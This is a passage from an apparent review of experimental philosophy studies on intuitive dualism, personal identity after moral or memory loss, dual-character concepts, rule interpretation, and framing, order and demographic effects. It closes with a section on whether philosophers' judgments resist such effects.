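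Adults give similar answers. In *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) told people that a device had copied a hamster molecule by molecule and that the copy was "100% identical". Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the copy had each of the original's features, including physical features such as a scar and mental features such as a fear of a cruel lab intern.

| What the device copied | Physical features | Mental or computational features |
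|---|---|---|
| A hamster called Jimmy | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| A hamster without a name | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| A human scientist | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| A robot | 5.93 | 5.94 |

Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that adults are intuitive dualists, who think of the mind as separate from the body. The comparison with the robot shows that people don't simply expect complicated features to copy badly. People also doubted more strongly that the hamster's mental features had been copied when they had to keep a difficult code in mind, or after they wrote about a time when intuition had served them well. This fits the idea that dualism is a default that people correct when they think carefully.

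But someone who isn't a dualist could also give these answers. One of the mental features was that Jimmy "vividly remembers his sister". The copy never met her, so someone who uses "remember" strictly might say that it only seems to remember her, even if its brain is exactly like Jimmy's. Asking whether the copy *believes* it has a sister would avoid this problem.

Memory also stood out in a much larger survey of 886 people from over 100 countries. Sytsma and Snater, in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, asked them about a duplicate of themselves, which was either an exact physical copy or an android with a computer simulation of their brain. For the physical copy, average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.66 for seeing colors, 4.88 for feeling pain, 4.79 for being conscious and 4.39 for having memories of past events. The averages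 for all 25 abilities and traits were above the midpoint, even though the story said that the scientists couldn't copy a soul or any other non-physical part. Individual answers varied widely, though.

In the brain-swap experiments, people who believed more strongly that mind and body are separate were slightly more likely to leave a fine with the original body, though they might be expected to say that a person goes wherever the mind goes. Protzko and colleagues suggest that these people think a person is more than a brain, and that something else stays in the body when the brain leaves. If so, someone could accept that a man's memories have moved and still think the man has stayed in his original body.

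Beliefs like this make the teleporter stories harder to interpret. A participant who says that the man on Mars isn't Derek may think that even a perfect copy would be someone else, or may doubt that the machine could copy Derek's mind. Forstmann and Burgmer found that people were less dualistic about an animal that scientists had rebuilt from its own molecules than about one made from new molecules. Weaver and Turri's machine sends only information. Nearly everyone who read about a single arrival still accepted that Derek had reached Venus, but they weren't asked what he remembered.

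## Do moral judgments change answers to questions that look factual?

What people think is good or bad affects how they answer some questions that sound factual, such as whether someone is an artist, whether he is still the man he used to be, or whether he has broken a rule.

### A painter who only cares about money

Greg makes his living from paintings that appear in galleries and museums. He doesn't care whether they are original or have any aesthetic value. He just follows the latest fashions and paints whatever will sell. Is he an artist?

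Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman used this story in a 2013 study. They proposed that people have two criteria for concepts such as "artist" and "scientist". The first is a set of concrete features, which for a scientist might include running experiments and writing papers. The second is the value those features normally serve, such as the pursuit of knowledge. Greg does what artists do without caring what art is for, so he should count as an artist by the first criterion but not the second. Tobia and colleagues later applied the same idea to "water", with hidden structure instead of a value as the second criterion.

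According to Phillips and Plunkett's *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (2023), the 2013 study tested the proposal by having participants read a story and rate two sentences from 1 to 7. For a scientist, one sentence was "There is a sense in which this person is a scientist." The other was that, if you think about "what it really means to be a scientist," this person isn't truly one. The table shows the average ratings for each type of concept, with one of the stories as an example.

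| Type of concept | Example | "There is a sense in which" it is one | It isn't truly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based | A scientist with no interest in finding correct answers | Just above the midpoint | Just above the midpoint |
| Ordinary | A pharmacist with no interest in helping people get well | High | Low |
| Natural kind | A striped zoo animal with a donkey's DNA | Low | High |

The pharmacist is a useful comparison because she has the wrong motives too. If people withheld job titles from anyone with the wrong motives, we would expect them to have hesitated to call her a pharmacist.

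Phillips and Plunkett repeated the study and got similar averages, but responses varied greatly from word to word. People mostly accepted that Greg was an artist, and they were just as willing to apply "criminal" and "theory" in the original stories. They mostly refused to apply "comedian", "mentor", "argument" and "minister". "Friend" was the only word for which people clearly agreed with both sentences. The middling averages in the 2013 study may therefore have come largely from combining scores for words that people accepted with scores for words they rejected.

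People can also give the double answer about ordinary words, agreeing both that there is a sense in which the word applies and that it does not truly apply. In one of Phillips and Plunkett's new stories, a translator with poor Chinese writes a table of contents with the wrong titles, order and page numbers. For stories like this one, agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 55 for "there is a sense in which" statements and 62 for "not truly" statements. Phillips and Plunkett conclude that a special kind of concept isn't needed to explain how people use "artist". In their view, people associate many criteria with any word, and the story and setting determine which ones seem relevant.

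To test the effect of the setting, they put Greg and nine similar cases into two kinds of conversation. For Greg, one was between artists gossiping in a café about whether he counts as an artist, and the other was between attorneys at a tax law firm who need to know because different tax laws apply to artists. Average agreement that the word applied rose from 54 in settings like the café to 59 in settings like the law firm, while agreement that it didn't apply fell from 49 to 42. These changes are small, and they are consistent with the view that "artist" has two criteria, since tax attorneys have no reason to use the one about values.

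Whether someone cares about the right things affects whether people call them a friend or a scientist, but it is doubtful that these words form a distinct class.

### Losing a conscience and losing a memory

In 2014 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that moral character affects whether people think a man is still Jim, even though a name such as "Jim" seems to have no ideal attached to it. In their story, Jim damages his brain in a car accident, and surgeons replace the damaged parts with tissue from a frozen stock. Some participants read that he then thinks and acts as before. Others read that he has lost all his memories, or that he can no longer tell right from wrong or feel moved by suffering. Participants rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

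Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, give the averages from this experiment and from their own version of it.

| After the operation | Strohminger and Nichols | Schwenkler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No psychological change | 2.34 | 1.93 |
| Memories gone | 3.68 | 2.73 |
| Conscience gone | 4.77 | 3.22 |

In the original experiment, people leaned towards saying he was no longer Jim only when he had lost his conscience. The gap between losing a conscience and losing memories was 0.58 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the later version, the gap was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Other studies have found a similar emphasis on morality in children aged eight to ten and in people whose spouses have dementia.

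In 2015 Kevin Tobia tested whether the direction of a moral change affects whether people think someone is still the same person. He borrowed the name and accident of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railroad worker who survived an iron rod through his head. In one version of Tobia's story, Phineas is kind before the accident and cruel afterwards, and in the other the change is reversed. A character named Art thinks that one person has changed, while another named Bart thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists. Participants rated whom they agreed with, from 1 (Art) to 7 (Bart).

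The average was about 3.3 when Phineas became cruel and 2.6 when he became kind. (Schwenkler and colleagues report these figures with the two labels apparently swapped.) The difference is about 0.36 standard deviations, and both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint. So people generally didn't think Phineas had become someone else, but they were more open to the idea when he became cruel. This is odd if they were only judging how much he had changed, because the two stories describe the same change in opposite directions.

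### A changed man or another man?

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that these experiments measure similarity, not numerical identity. If Jim loses his conscience, we might well say he is "a different person", but we don't think that his debts have disappeared or that he needs a new passport.

Some languages make it easier to test the distinction between being the same thing and being just like it. In Lithuanian, *tas pats* can mean one and the same thing (numerical identity), while *toks pats* can mean something just like it. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes research in Lithuania by Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika. When the researchers made clear that they meant numerical identity, participants were more willing to say that a man who had lost his memories was the same person.

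Schwenkler and colleagues found a way to ask the question in English. They told Tobia's story to about 300 people and got almost the same difference between the two directions, with averages of 3.32 and 2.65. They also asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. After leaving out the 33 participants who answered three or more, 92% said "one" when Phineas became cruel and 93% when he became kind. In both versions, participants also strongly agreed that the man had originally been one way and that an accident had made him the other.

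The result was similar for Jim. The share who counted one person was 86% when he was psychologically unchanged, 91% when he had no memories and 93% when he had no conscience. If losing a conscience made people think somebody new had appeared, fewer should have counted one person in that version.

This is strong evidence that most people don't literally think Phineas has been replaced. But someone who believed a new person now occupied Phineas's body might still count one person, because the story contains only one body. A further study could test this with a story in which a ghost permanently takes over Phineas's body and his own mind ceases to exist. If participants counted two people in that story, we could be more confident that they counted one in the original because they thought Phineas had survived.

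### Which patient would you save?

Everett and colleagues replied to Starmans and Bloom with an experiment about duties. We have duties to our parents that we don't have to strangers, and those duties remain even if our parents change their hair or their jobs. Everett and colleagues reasoned that if people think they owe less to a loved one who has lost their conscience, they must be thinking of more than similarity.

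The researchers asked 290 Americans to think of someone close to them (the "partner"), such as a husband or a friend. In the story, a mad scientist swaps the brains of the partner and a stranger. Depending on the version, both patients then think and act as before, both lose their memories, or both lose their consciences. Participants said which patient was their partner. They then learned that both patients would die without an injection and that they had to choose who would get the only dose.

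In a second experiment, 288 new participants read the same story, but the choice was which patient to take home and care for until death. In both experiments, participants could answer "neither" to each question.

| What happened to both patients | Neither is my partner (first experiment) | Save neither | Neither is my partner (second experiment) | Care for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychological change | 18% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
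| Lost their memories | 32% | 5% | 31% | 28% |
| Lost their consciences | 40% | 23% | 33% | 32% |

In the first experiment, the share of participants who said that neither patient was their partner rose from 18% to 40% when the patients had lost their consciences. This looks like a judgment about who someone is, since participants had to identify their partner rather than rate how much anyone had changed. In the second experiment, participants were given the same story and question, but the share rose only from 26% to 33%, which could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues couldn't explain why the first result didn't replicate.

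The answers about duties don't support their argument very well either. In the first experiment, 32% said neither patient was their partner after both had lost their memories, but only 5% would have let both die. So most of those who thought their partner was gone must still have been willing to save somebody. When the patients had lost their consciences, 23% would have saved neither, even though that meant wasting the injection. They may have thought people without a conscience were dangerous or less worth saving, which would explain their choice whether or not they thought either patient was their partner.

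Everett and colleagues also doubt that we can completely separate similarity from identity. On Parfit's view, what matters in survival is how strongly a later person is psychologically connected to an earlier one, and shared character is part of that connection. This view may be reasonable, but that doesn't show that participants had it in mind, and most of them counted only one person in the stories about Phineas and Jim.

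Another experiment found no effect on a practical question. Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Tobia told people about Robin, who signs a document refusing resuscitation if she ever has a certain medical condition. She later develops dementia and loses either her good moral traits or her bad ones. Participants were no less inclined to say that doctors should follow the document when she had lost the good traits than when she had lost the bad ones. If they had seen the Robin without good traits as more of a stranger, they might have doubted that the original Robin could decide for her.

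### Failing to be yourself

In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe accepts that Phineas is obviously still Phineas in one sense. But he thinks similarity is the wrong explanation for Tobia's result, because that explanation would imply that a good man is more similar to a bad one than a bad man is to a good one.

Knobe argues instead that "Phineas" works like "artist". A new song can be hip-hop and still miss what hip-hop is all about. Similarly, he argues, people have a view of what Phineas is "really all about", and the man after the accident can fail to live up to it. When someone says of an old friend "It isn't even really him anymore", the remark makes sense only because he is still that friend, since nobody would complain that a stranger had failed to be their friend.

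On this account, the direction of change matters because people tend to think there is good in everyone deep down. A kind Phineas who becomes cruel betrays what he was, but people disagree about a cruel Phineas who becomes kind. Some think he has lost his true nature, and others think he has finally found it. People seem to think about things other than humans in a similar way. In one study, participants were more inclined to say that a physics paper called "Atom Dynamics" was no longer really that paper when its authors had cut the good sections rather than the bad ones.

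To test his idea, Knobe gave 205 people one of Tobia's two stories. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that there is a sense in which the man is clearly still Phineas, but that ultimately he isn't truly Phineas at all. The average was 5.5 when he became cruel and 4.6 when he became kind. People who read the story in which he became kind disagreed widely, as we would expect if people have different views about what a cruel man is like deep down.

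The 5.5 rating is weak evidence by itself, because people readily accept similar statements about a bad table of contents. The difference between the two groups is better evidence, because both rated the same statement and a general liking for hedged statements should have affected them equally. It would help to test a morally neutral change too, such as a lively Phineas who becomes quiet. If people also agreed with the statement about him, they might just mean that he has changed a lot.

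### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed about a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart thought the rule's wording plainly covers an ordinary car, even if it's unclear whether it covers roller skates and toy cars. Fuller replied by asking whether the rule would forbid a working Second World War truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it endangers nobody. Fuller thought we can't tell whether a rule applies to something until we know what good the rule is supposed to do.

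Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested which view better describes how people judge. They began with 272 volunteers and a simpler rule, in which a restaurant owner bans dogs after one runs around, barks and bothers the customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases.

| What the customer brings | Said it broke the rule |
|---|---|
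| A quiet dog that looks like a toy | 90% |
| A guide dog | 48% |
| A stuffed dog (taxidermy) | 44% |
| A robot dog | 27% |
| A cat | 23% |
| A goldfish | 7% |

People were sure that the guide dog was a dog, rating this 6.45 out of 7 on average, yet about half said that it didn't break a rule against dogs. The quiet dog bothered customers no more than the guide dog did, so the rule's stated purpose can't explain why people treated the two dogs differently. People may have thought it would be wrong to turn away someone who needs a guide dog.

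In the next experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park. Another rule banned shoes in an apartment because the owner wanted to keep it clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of this rule without dirtying anything, while a barefoot visitor with muddy feet follows the wording but dirties the apartment. The table shows how likely people were to say that someone had broken the rule.

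| | Defeats the rule's purpose | Doesn't defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the wording | 93% | 62% |
| Keeps to the wording | 22% | 4% |

Wording mattered more than purpose, but purpose still made a difference of 31 percentage points when someone broke the wording and 18 when they didn't. The one exception to the overall pattern was the park story, where the harmless vehicle was a toy car. People didn't think the toy car broke the wording, giving it an average rating of 2.53 on a scale from 1 ("clearly not") to 7 ("clearly yes"). They may have thought that a toy car isn't a vehicle, so we can't infer from the experiment what they would say about Fuller's truck.

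Some evidence also suggests that individuals are drawn to both a rule's wording and its purpose. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, reanalyses an experiment by Brian Flanagan and colleagues in which each participant judged four cases. Most followed the wording in some cases and the purpose in others, which could just mean that some cases are easier than others. But in research led by Guilherme de Almeida, people tended to agree both that someone had broken a rule "in a narrow sense" and that he hadn't truly broken it.

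Even so, a person who says that the memorial truck is allowed in the park may be sure it is a vehicle. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* separates these questions by showing people pairs of possible vehicles. Some people choose the better example of a vehicle, while others choose the worse violation of the rule. If an ambulance ranked high as an example of a vehicle but low as a violation, people would be making an exception to the rule rather than using "vehicle" in an unusual sense.

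### Part of the concept or a bias?

In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe distinguishes two general explanations for moral effects like these. Moral considerations may be part of how people understand such questions, so that someone who ignored a rule's purpose would be missing part of what a rule is. Or people may understand the questions as purely factual, but something else distorts their answers. For example, they may dislike the cruel Phineas so much that they don't want to call him by the kind man's name.

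If morality's effect on these judgments is a bias, people should be able to correct for it by thinking carefully, but if morality is part of the concept, the effect should remain. The research on rules gives some support to each view. Struchiner and colleagues found that when conditions favored spontaneous judgments, people were more likely to say that someone had broken a rule if he deserved blame. This effect disappeared when conditions encouraged analysis, as we would expect of a bias. But in the experiment with four rules, participants also answered separate questions about each rule's wording and purpose, and the purpose still affected whether they said someone had broken the rule. Perhaps a rule's purpose is part of how people understand it, while their feelings about the rule-breaker are a distraction.

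Another test is to let people compare cases. Tobia gave each participant only one story about Phineas, so nobody could see that the two changes were the reverse of each other. After seeing both stories, people who had merely reacted to the cruelty might give the same answer to each, while people who think that everyone is good deep down should still answer differently and be able to say why. Participants might also give matching answers just to look consistent, so it would help to ask which of their answers they now think was wrong.

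According to Everett and colleagues, participants in studies of moral character and identity typically rate a series of changes, which lets them compare different losses. They still say that losing moral traits makes someone more of a different person than losing memories does. The emphasis on morality therefore seems unlikely to be a mistake that people would correct once they saw the alternatives. But these ratings may only show which changes people consider most profound, not that they think anyone has been replaced.

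By contrast, if the setting determines which criteria are relevant, as Phillips and Plunkett propose, people may keep their answers after reflection and comparison but should change them when they learn why someone is asking. A painter gossiping about Greg could then say he isn't an artist, and an attorney preparing Greg's taxes could say he is, without either being mistaken.

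## Do answers depend on how, and to whom, the question is put?

In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams described what was in effect one operation in two ways and reached opposite verdicts. In the first version, a machine swaps the minds of two people, and a torturer will then hurt one of them. Before the swap, a selfish person would want the torturer to choose the body he is about to leave, as if he expected to go wherever his mind goes. The second version describes the same swap to the reader, as one of the two people, without mentioning the other. Somebody will torture you tomorrow, after your memories have been replaced with a stranger's. Williams thought you would still be frightened, as if you expected to stay with your body.

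According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, Williams trusted the fear more and took it to support the view that a person goes where the body goes. Other philosophers have concluded more generally that if presentation alone can reverse a verdict, perhaps we shouldn't trust verdicts on such stories at all.

### Does the patient survive?

In *Intuitions about personal identity*, Nichols and Bruno (2010) tested whether ordinary people's verdicts reverse in this way. In one story, doctors move a patient's brain into a new body. People rated from 0 to 9 whether the patient survived, averaging 5.95 when his memories and character came through intact and 4.09 when they didn't. In another story, doctors have to wipe a patient's mind to stop an infection and then give him painful injections. People tended to say he would feel the pain, so here they didn't treat memories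 and character as necessary for survival. Williams had suspected that the word "you" made the difference, but Nichols and Bruno got the same pattern whether both stories were about "you" or about somebody else.

The reversal was weaker than Williams's argument suggests. An average of 4.09 is only just below the midpoint of 4.5, so people were far from sure that the patient without his memories was gone. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports larger tests, with 733 people in one experiment and 1,109 in another, in which the operation either succeeded or failed. Most people said that they survived in every version, even when neither the mind nor the body carried on. The researchers suggest that people have a very undemanding idea of survival, such as a featureless soul that needs neither. (They had to exclude about half of the original participants, mostly for failing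 comprehension questions.)

However, participants who read about the injections had to say whether they would feel the pain, while the others had to say whether they survived. The table shows the correlation between the success of the operation and people's answers in the smaller experiment, calculated from the published test statistics. A correlation of 0 would mean that success made no difference.

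| Operation | "Do you survive the procedure?" | "Will you feel the pain?" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors move the mind to a new body | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Doctors wipe the mind | 0.34 | 0.01 |

In both stories, success affected the answers of people asked whether they survived, but hardly affected those of people asked whether they would feel the pain. The injections and the pain question always appeared together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one caused the difference.

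Nichols and Bruno had suggested one possible explanation, that we picture somebody in pain after the operation and attribute the pain to the original patient because the story includes no other candidate. The researchers tested this by giving the patient who wakes up a different name and asking participants whether they were that person. Across these stories, 62.5% said yes, but more than a third said no. Some of the people who said they "survived" may have meant only that the patient lived through surgery.

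The researchers see no special reason to distrust stories about personal identity, since people can say "yes" every time without contradiction if they believe that keeping either the mind or the body is enough to survive. But both bodies stay alive in Williams's original exchange, so this belief implies that a person whose mind moves and whose body stays behind survives as two people, which is the problem of fission again. The newer brain-transfer story avoids this by destroying the old body, so it doesn't test whether people's verdicts on the original exchange are consistent.

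### General questions and particular cases

Nichols and Bruno also asked people in general terms what it takes to survive. People tended to mention memories and other psychological traits, and this emphasis largely remained after they had considered a concrete case that inclined them toward the opposite view. Nichols and Bruno take this as some support for the psychological view. The support is limited, because when people had to say whether mind or body mattered more, the majority who chose the mind was too small to distinguish from an even split.

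A similar gap appears in research on free will. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) describes an experiment about "Universe A", where earlier events completely determine everything that happens. Some participants were asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and most said no. Others read about Bill, who lives there and kills his wife and children, and most said Bill was fully responsible.

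If nobody in Universe A can be responsible, then Bill can't be, so at least one of these majorities must be wrong. Knobe calls this inconsistency, meaning that people's answers to different questions can't all be true. He distinguishes it from instability, in which something outside the question, such as a bad smell in the room, changes people's answers to the same question. Inconsistency can be stable, since people may give the same two incompatible answers year after year.

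Smaller changes in wording can matter too. McDonald et al. (2021) analysed many experiments on valence framing, in which researchers describe the same option by its good or its bad outcome. The standard example in ethics is the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) cites a finding that people are more willing to pull the lever when asked about saving the five than when asked about killing the one, even though they know in both cases that five will live and one will die.

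### "You" or "John"

The word "you" made no difference to Nichols and Bruno's results, but it can affect answers in other cases. De Freitas and Rips found that people were more willing to identify with a copy after imagining themselves in its position. Two experiments in Demaree-Cotton's review show that the effect on moral judgments can be large.

| Judgment | The story is about "you" | The story is about someone else |
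|---|---|---|
| Shooting one captive to save the others is a moral duty | 19% | 53% |
| Diverting the trolley to kill one and save five is permissible | 65% | 90% |

Demaree-Cotton doubts that these are framing effects. John is a stranger, but people know a good deal about themselves, including how they would feel afterwards and whether they could go through with it. These facts may affect what a person ought to do. If so, replacing "John" with "you" changes the case, and someone can answer the two versions differently without making a mistake.

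Her explanation also suggests why the same change had no effect on the mind-wiping story. How brave or squeamish you are doesn't affect whether a patient with an erased mind would feel an injection.

### What people read first

People may also answer differently depending on which story came before. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested this in 2008 with the case of Mr. Truetemp, who doesn't know that a surgeon has put a thermometer in his head. The device gives him correct thoughts about the temperature, and he accepts them without knowing why. The researchers asked people whether he *knows* that it is 104 degrees.

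Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether a man in a puzzling case knew something. They were more inclined to say he did after reading a clear case of ignorance, and less inclined after a clear case of knowledge. This makes sense if people judge a puzzling case by contrast with whatever they have just been thinking about. Philosophers cited the result widely, but the evidence was weak. The overall difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048).

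Knobe reports that Adrian Ziółkowski later repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish. The combined effect was only 0.07 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance. A further replication with 1,626 people found almost identical averages whatever people had read first. The order of the stories didn't explain why Ziółkowski's participants disagreed about Truetemp, with some sure that he knew, some sure that he didn't and many undecided.

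The order in which people read trolley cases affects their answers, but only in some sequences. In one experiment, 94% of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley if they read that case first, but only 78% did if they had already read about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Reading about diverting the trolley first made no such difference to judgments about the push, which 46% accepted in one order and 48% in the other. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann think people normally focus on the five they would save by diverting the trolley. They suggest that the footbridge case draws attention to the one who dies, so readers then notice the person on the side track.

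Other influences from outside the story have mostly disappeared when studied more closely. In one experiment with 57 people, those who had drunk something bitter judged other people's behavior much more harshly, but a replication with 1,137 people found no such effect. Across 51 studies of disgust and moral judgment, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and it disappeared after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

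By contrast, a replication project repeated experiments in this field that had mostly varied the text itself, and 90% succeeded. The Experimental Philosophy Blog also distinguishes framing effects, which still look solid, from the effects of subtle cues in people's surroundings, many of which have failed to replicate. People's answers seem to depend much more on what they read than on cues such as the smell of the room.

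### How many people change their answer?

Demaree-Cotton used percentages to estimate how many people's answers a framing effect changes, which averages don't show. In one experiment, participants read two versions of a story about a man who lies to sell a defective car, one in which the buyer is a stranger and one in which the buyer is a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. From this 22-point difference, she estimates that about 22 in every 100 people would have answered differently if they had read the versions in the other order. Across 30 statistically significant framing effects on moral judgments, the average was about one in five.

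This is a minimum for those cases. If 10 people in every 100 switched from yes to no and another 10 switched from no to yes, the percentages wouldn't change, although 20 people had switched. But Demaree-Cotton averaged only cases in which the presentation made a detectable difference, so a randomly chosen change of presentation probably changes fewer people's answers. It is also unclear whether the same fifth of people always switch or everyone switches about a fifth of the time.

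Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups can't accurately estimate framing effects, so they tested the same people with both versions. This is an improvement, but researchers should also give some participants the same wording twice as a baseline, because some people who answer two versions differently would also have answered one version differently on two occasions. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students, for example, often changed their minds about parachutes when asked the same question again.

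Counting how many people switch answers also misses changes in conviction. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow accepts that framing may not change most people's moral answers, but points out that it can still affect how strongly they hold them.

Demaree-Cotton's figure applies to moral questions and may not hold for questions about what exists or what kind of thing something is. In the catoblepas experiments, an extreme comparison, most people agreed with whichever statement they saw about whether the beast was real. If we treat the two statements as opposites, then by her arithmetic at least 71 in every 100 people would have taken the opposite view if they had seen the other statement. However, few people have a settled view about catoblepas, and the way people apply a word like "skunk" should be harder to influence.

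### Do different groups of people disagree?

Experimental philosophers also disagree about how much answers depend on who is answering. In 2019 Knobe argued, citing 30 studies, that answers are surprisingly similar across demographic groups. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied with a list of studies that found differences. The draft they summarized in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* listed 90 studies. The published version, *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery 2021), lists 100 and accuses Knobe of cherry-picking.

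Both sides cite real results, and they disagree partly because they mean different things by "demographic". Stich and Machery include personality and thinking style as well as culture, age and gender. Knobe agrees that personality and thinking style are related to some answers, and he never meant to deny this.

The same results can show both a difference and a similarity between groups. Knobe's main example in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* is children, who don't answer exactly as adults do but often show the same peculiar patterns. He also mentions unpublished data from six countries on the story in which a man becomes morally better or worse. In five of them, people were significantly more inclined to say that the original man was gone when he became worse than when he became better, as Tobia had found. In the sixth, the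 Netherlands, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Westerners and Asians differ in how they judge whom a name refers to, but the difference is small. Suppose the only thing John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, but Gödel stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about Gödel or Schmidt? A 2004 study found that Westerners were divided, while a strong majority of Asian participants chose Schmidt. Later studies found a smaller gap. When Knobe pooled the data from this story and others like it, Westerners chose the person with the name over the person who fit the description 56% of the time, and Asian participants did so 45% of the time.

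With enough participants, a gap of 11 percentage points is statistically reliable, so the studies can reasonably go on Stich and Machery's list. But knowing where somebody comes from does little to help predict their answer, because people disagree nearly as much within each group as between groups. Two randomly chosen Western answers would match about 51% of the time, and a Western and an Asian answer about 49% of the time.

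The boat survey, also on Stich and Machery's list, gives a different result for some pairs of groups. By the percentages for Drifter, two Italians would agree about 70% of the time, but an Italian and a member of the Nasa people would agree only about 37% of the time. The ten-country study of lemons and water, another item on the list, also found large differences. So even if similarity across cultures is more common than philosophers had expected, researchers need to check for it on each question.

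Knobe's best examples involve questions that divide people everywhere. In a survey about whether people could have free will in a universe like Universe A, 47% of participants thought they could and 53% thought they couldn't, with no significant difference between world regions. Men and women also gave a similar spread of answers about whether people on Earth and Twin Earth mean the same thing by "water". Asking a more diverse group would be fairer in such cases, but it wouldn't end the disagreement.

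Stich and Machery reasonably reply that the studies that failed to replicate came from just two papers, which attracted attention because they challenged how philosophers work. Stich and Machery knew of no published attempt to replicate the cross-cultural or developmental studies that Knobe cited as evidence of similarity.

### When is a changed answer a mistake?

A change in people's answers shows an error only if the two answers can't both be right. To find out whether they can, we have to compare the facts in the two versions and what the question means in each.

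| What the researchers changed | Could both answers be right? |
|---|---|
| "Saving five" became "killing one" | No, because pulling the lever has the same results |
| A question about everyone in Universe A became a question about Bill | No, because Bill is one of the people there |
| "John" became "you" | Yes, if facts about the person acting are morally relevant |
| "Do you survive?" became "Will you feel the pain?" | Possibly, if some people take "survive" to mean "live through surgery" |
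| A chemistry class became a town's rule about pools | Yes, if "water" has two senses or people are judging what the rule should cover |
| The altered animal's offspring disappeared from the story | Yes, because people had less information |

Even when one answer must be wrong, the experiment doesn't show which one. Philosophers who discount the verdict about Bill, for example, need a reason to think that his crime distorts people's judgment. An early hypothesis was that more upsetting crimes make people more willing to hold someone responsible, but Knobe, who helped propose it, says later research showed it was false.

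The first answer is not always the better one. Suppose someone approves of pulling the lever to divert the trolley, then changes their mind after reading about the footbridge. They may have been misled by a superficial resemblance, or they may only then have noticed that somebody is standing on the side track. We could ask them what they think they had overlooked. If they mention the person on the track, the order of the stories has affected their answer by drawing their attention to something that matters.

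## Do experts or careful reflection settle the hard cases?

Most participants in these experiments are laypeople who read a story once and answer fairly quickly. Some philosophers therefore think the results matter less than they seem to. In their view, people with professional training in applying concepts, or people who think hard before answering, would agree more and be less easily swayed by things like the order of the stories. The appeal to training is called the expertise defense, and the appeal to careful thought is called the reflection defense.

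*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) quotes two defenders of reflection. Kirk Ludwig argues that some concepts have so many connections to others that applying them correctly may take "considerable reflection". Antti Kauppinen says that when philosophers describe what we would say about a case, they mean what "competent and careful users" of the concept would say, not what people say without thinking.

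The expertise defense works only if philosophers' judgments are both different from other people's and better, as Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich pointed out in 2013. A difference alone wouldn't be enough, because philosophy students might just learn their teachers' answers. Philosophers' judgments would also have to depend less on irrelevant details.

### Philosophers and the trolley

People are less willing to divert a runaway trolley if they have just read about pushing a man off a footbridge. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups with cases like these, and the order of the cases affected all three groups about equally.

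The order of the stories also seemed to affect which principle the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of the double effect, using someone's death to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. This would explain why it might be acceptable to divert the trolley but not to push the man. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (2012), 62% of the philosophers who read about diverting the trolley first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read about the push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of stories, the figures were 70% and 28%. Even among people with a PhD in philosophy and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers were choosing principles to justify verdicts they had already reached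 for other reasons.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a larger study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, didn't replicate the effect on principles. In that study, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other. It did replicate the effect on the cases themselves, and the 497 philosophers were no less affected than 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as equally good or bad when the story about diverting the trolley came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

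The researchers also gave participants a problem in which a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program would certainly save 200 of them. The other would have a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people each program would save, and others read how many would die.

| Group | Chose the gamble when the story counted deaths | Chose the gamble when it counted lives saved |
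|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

(The figures combine this story with a similar one about a nuclear accident.)

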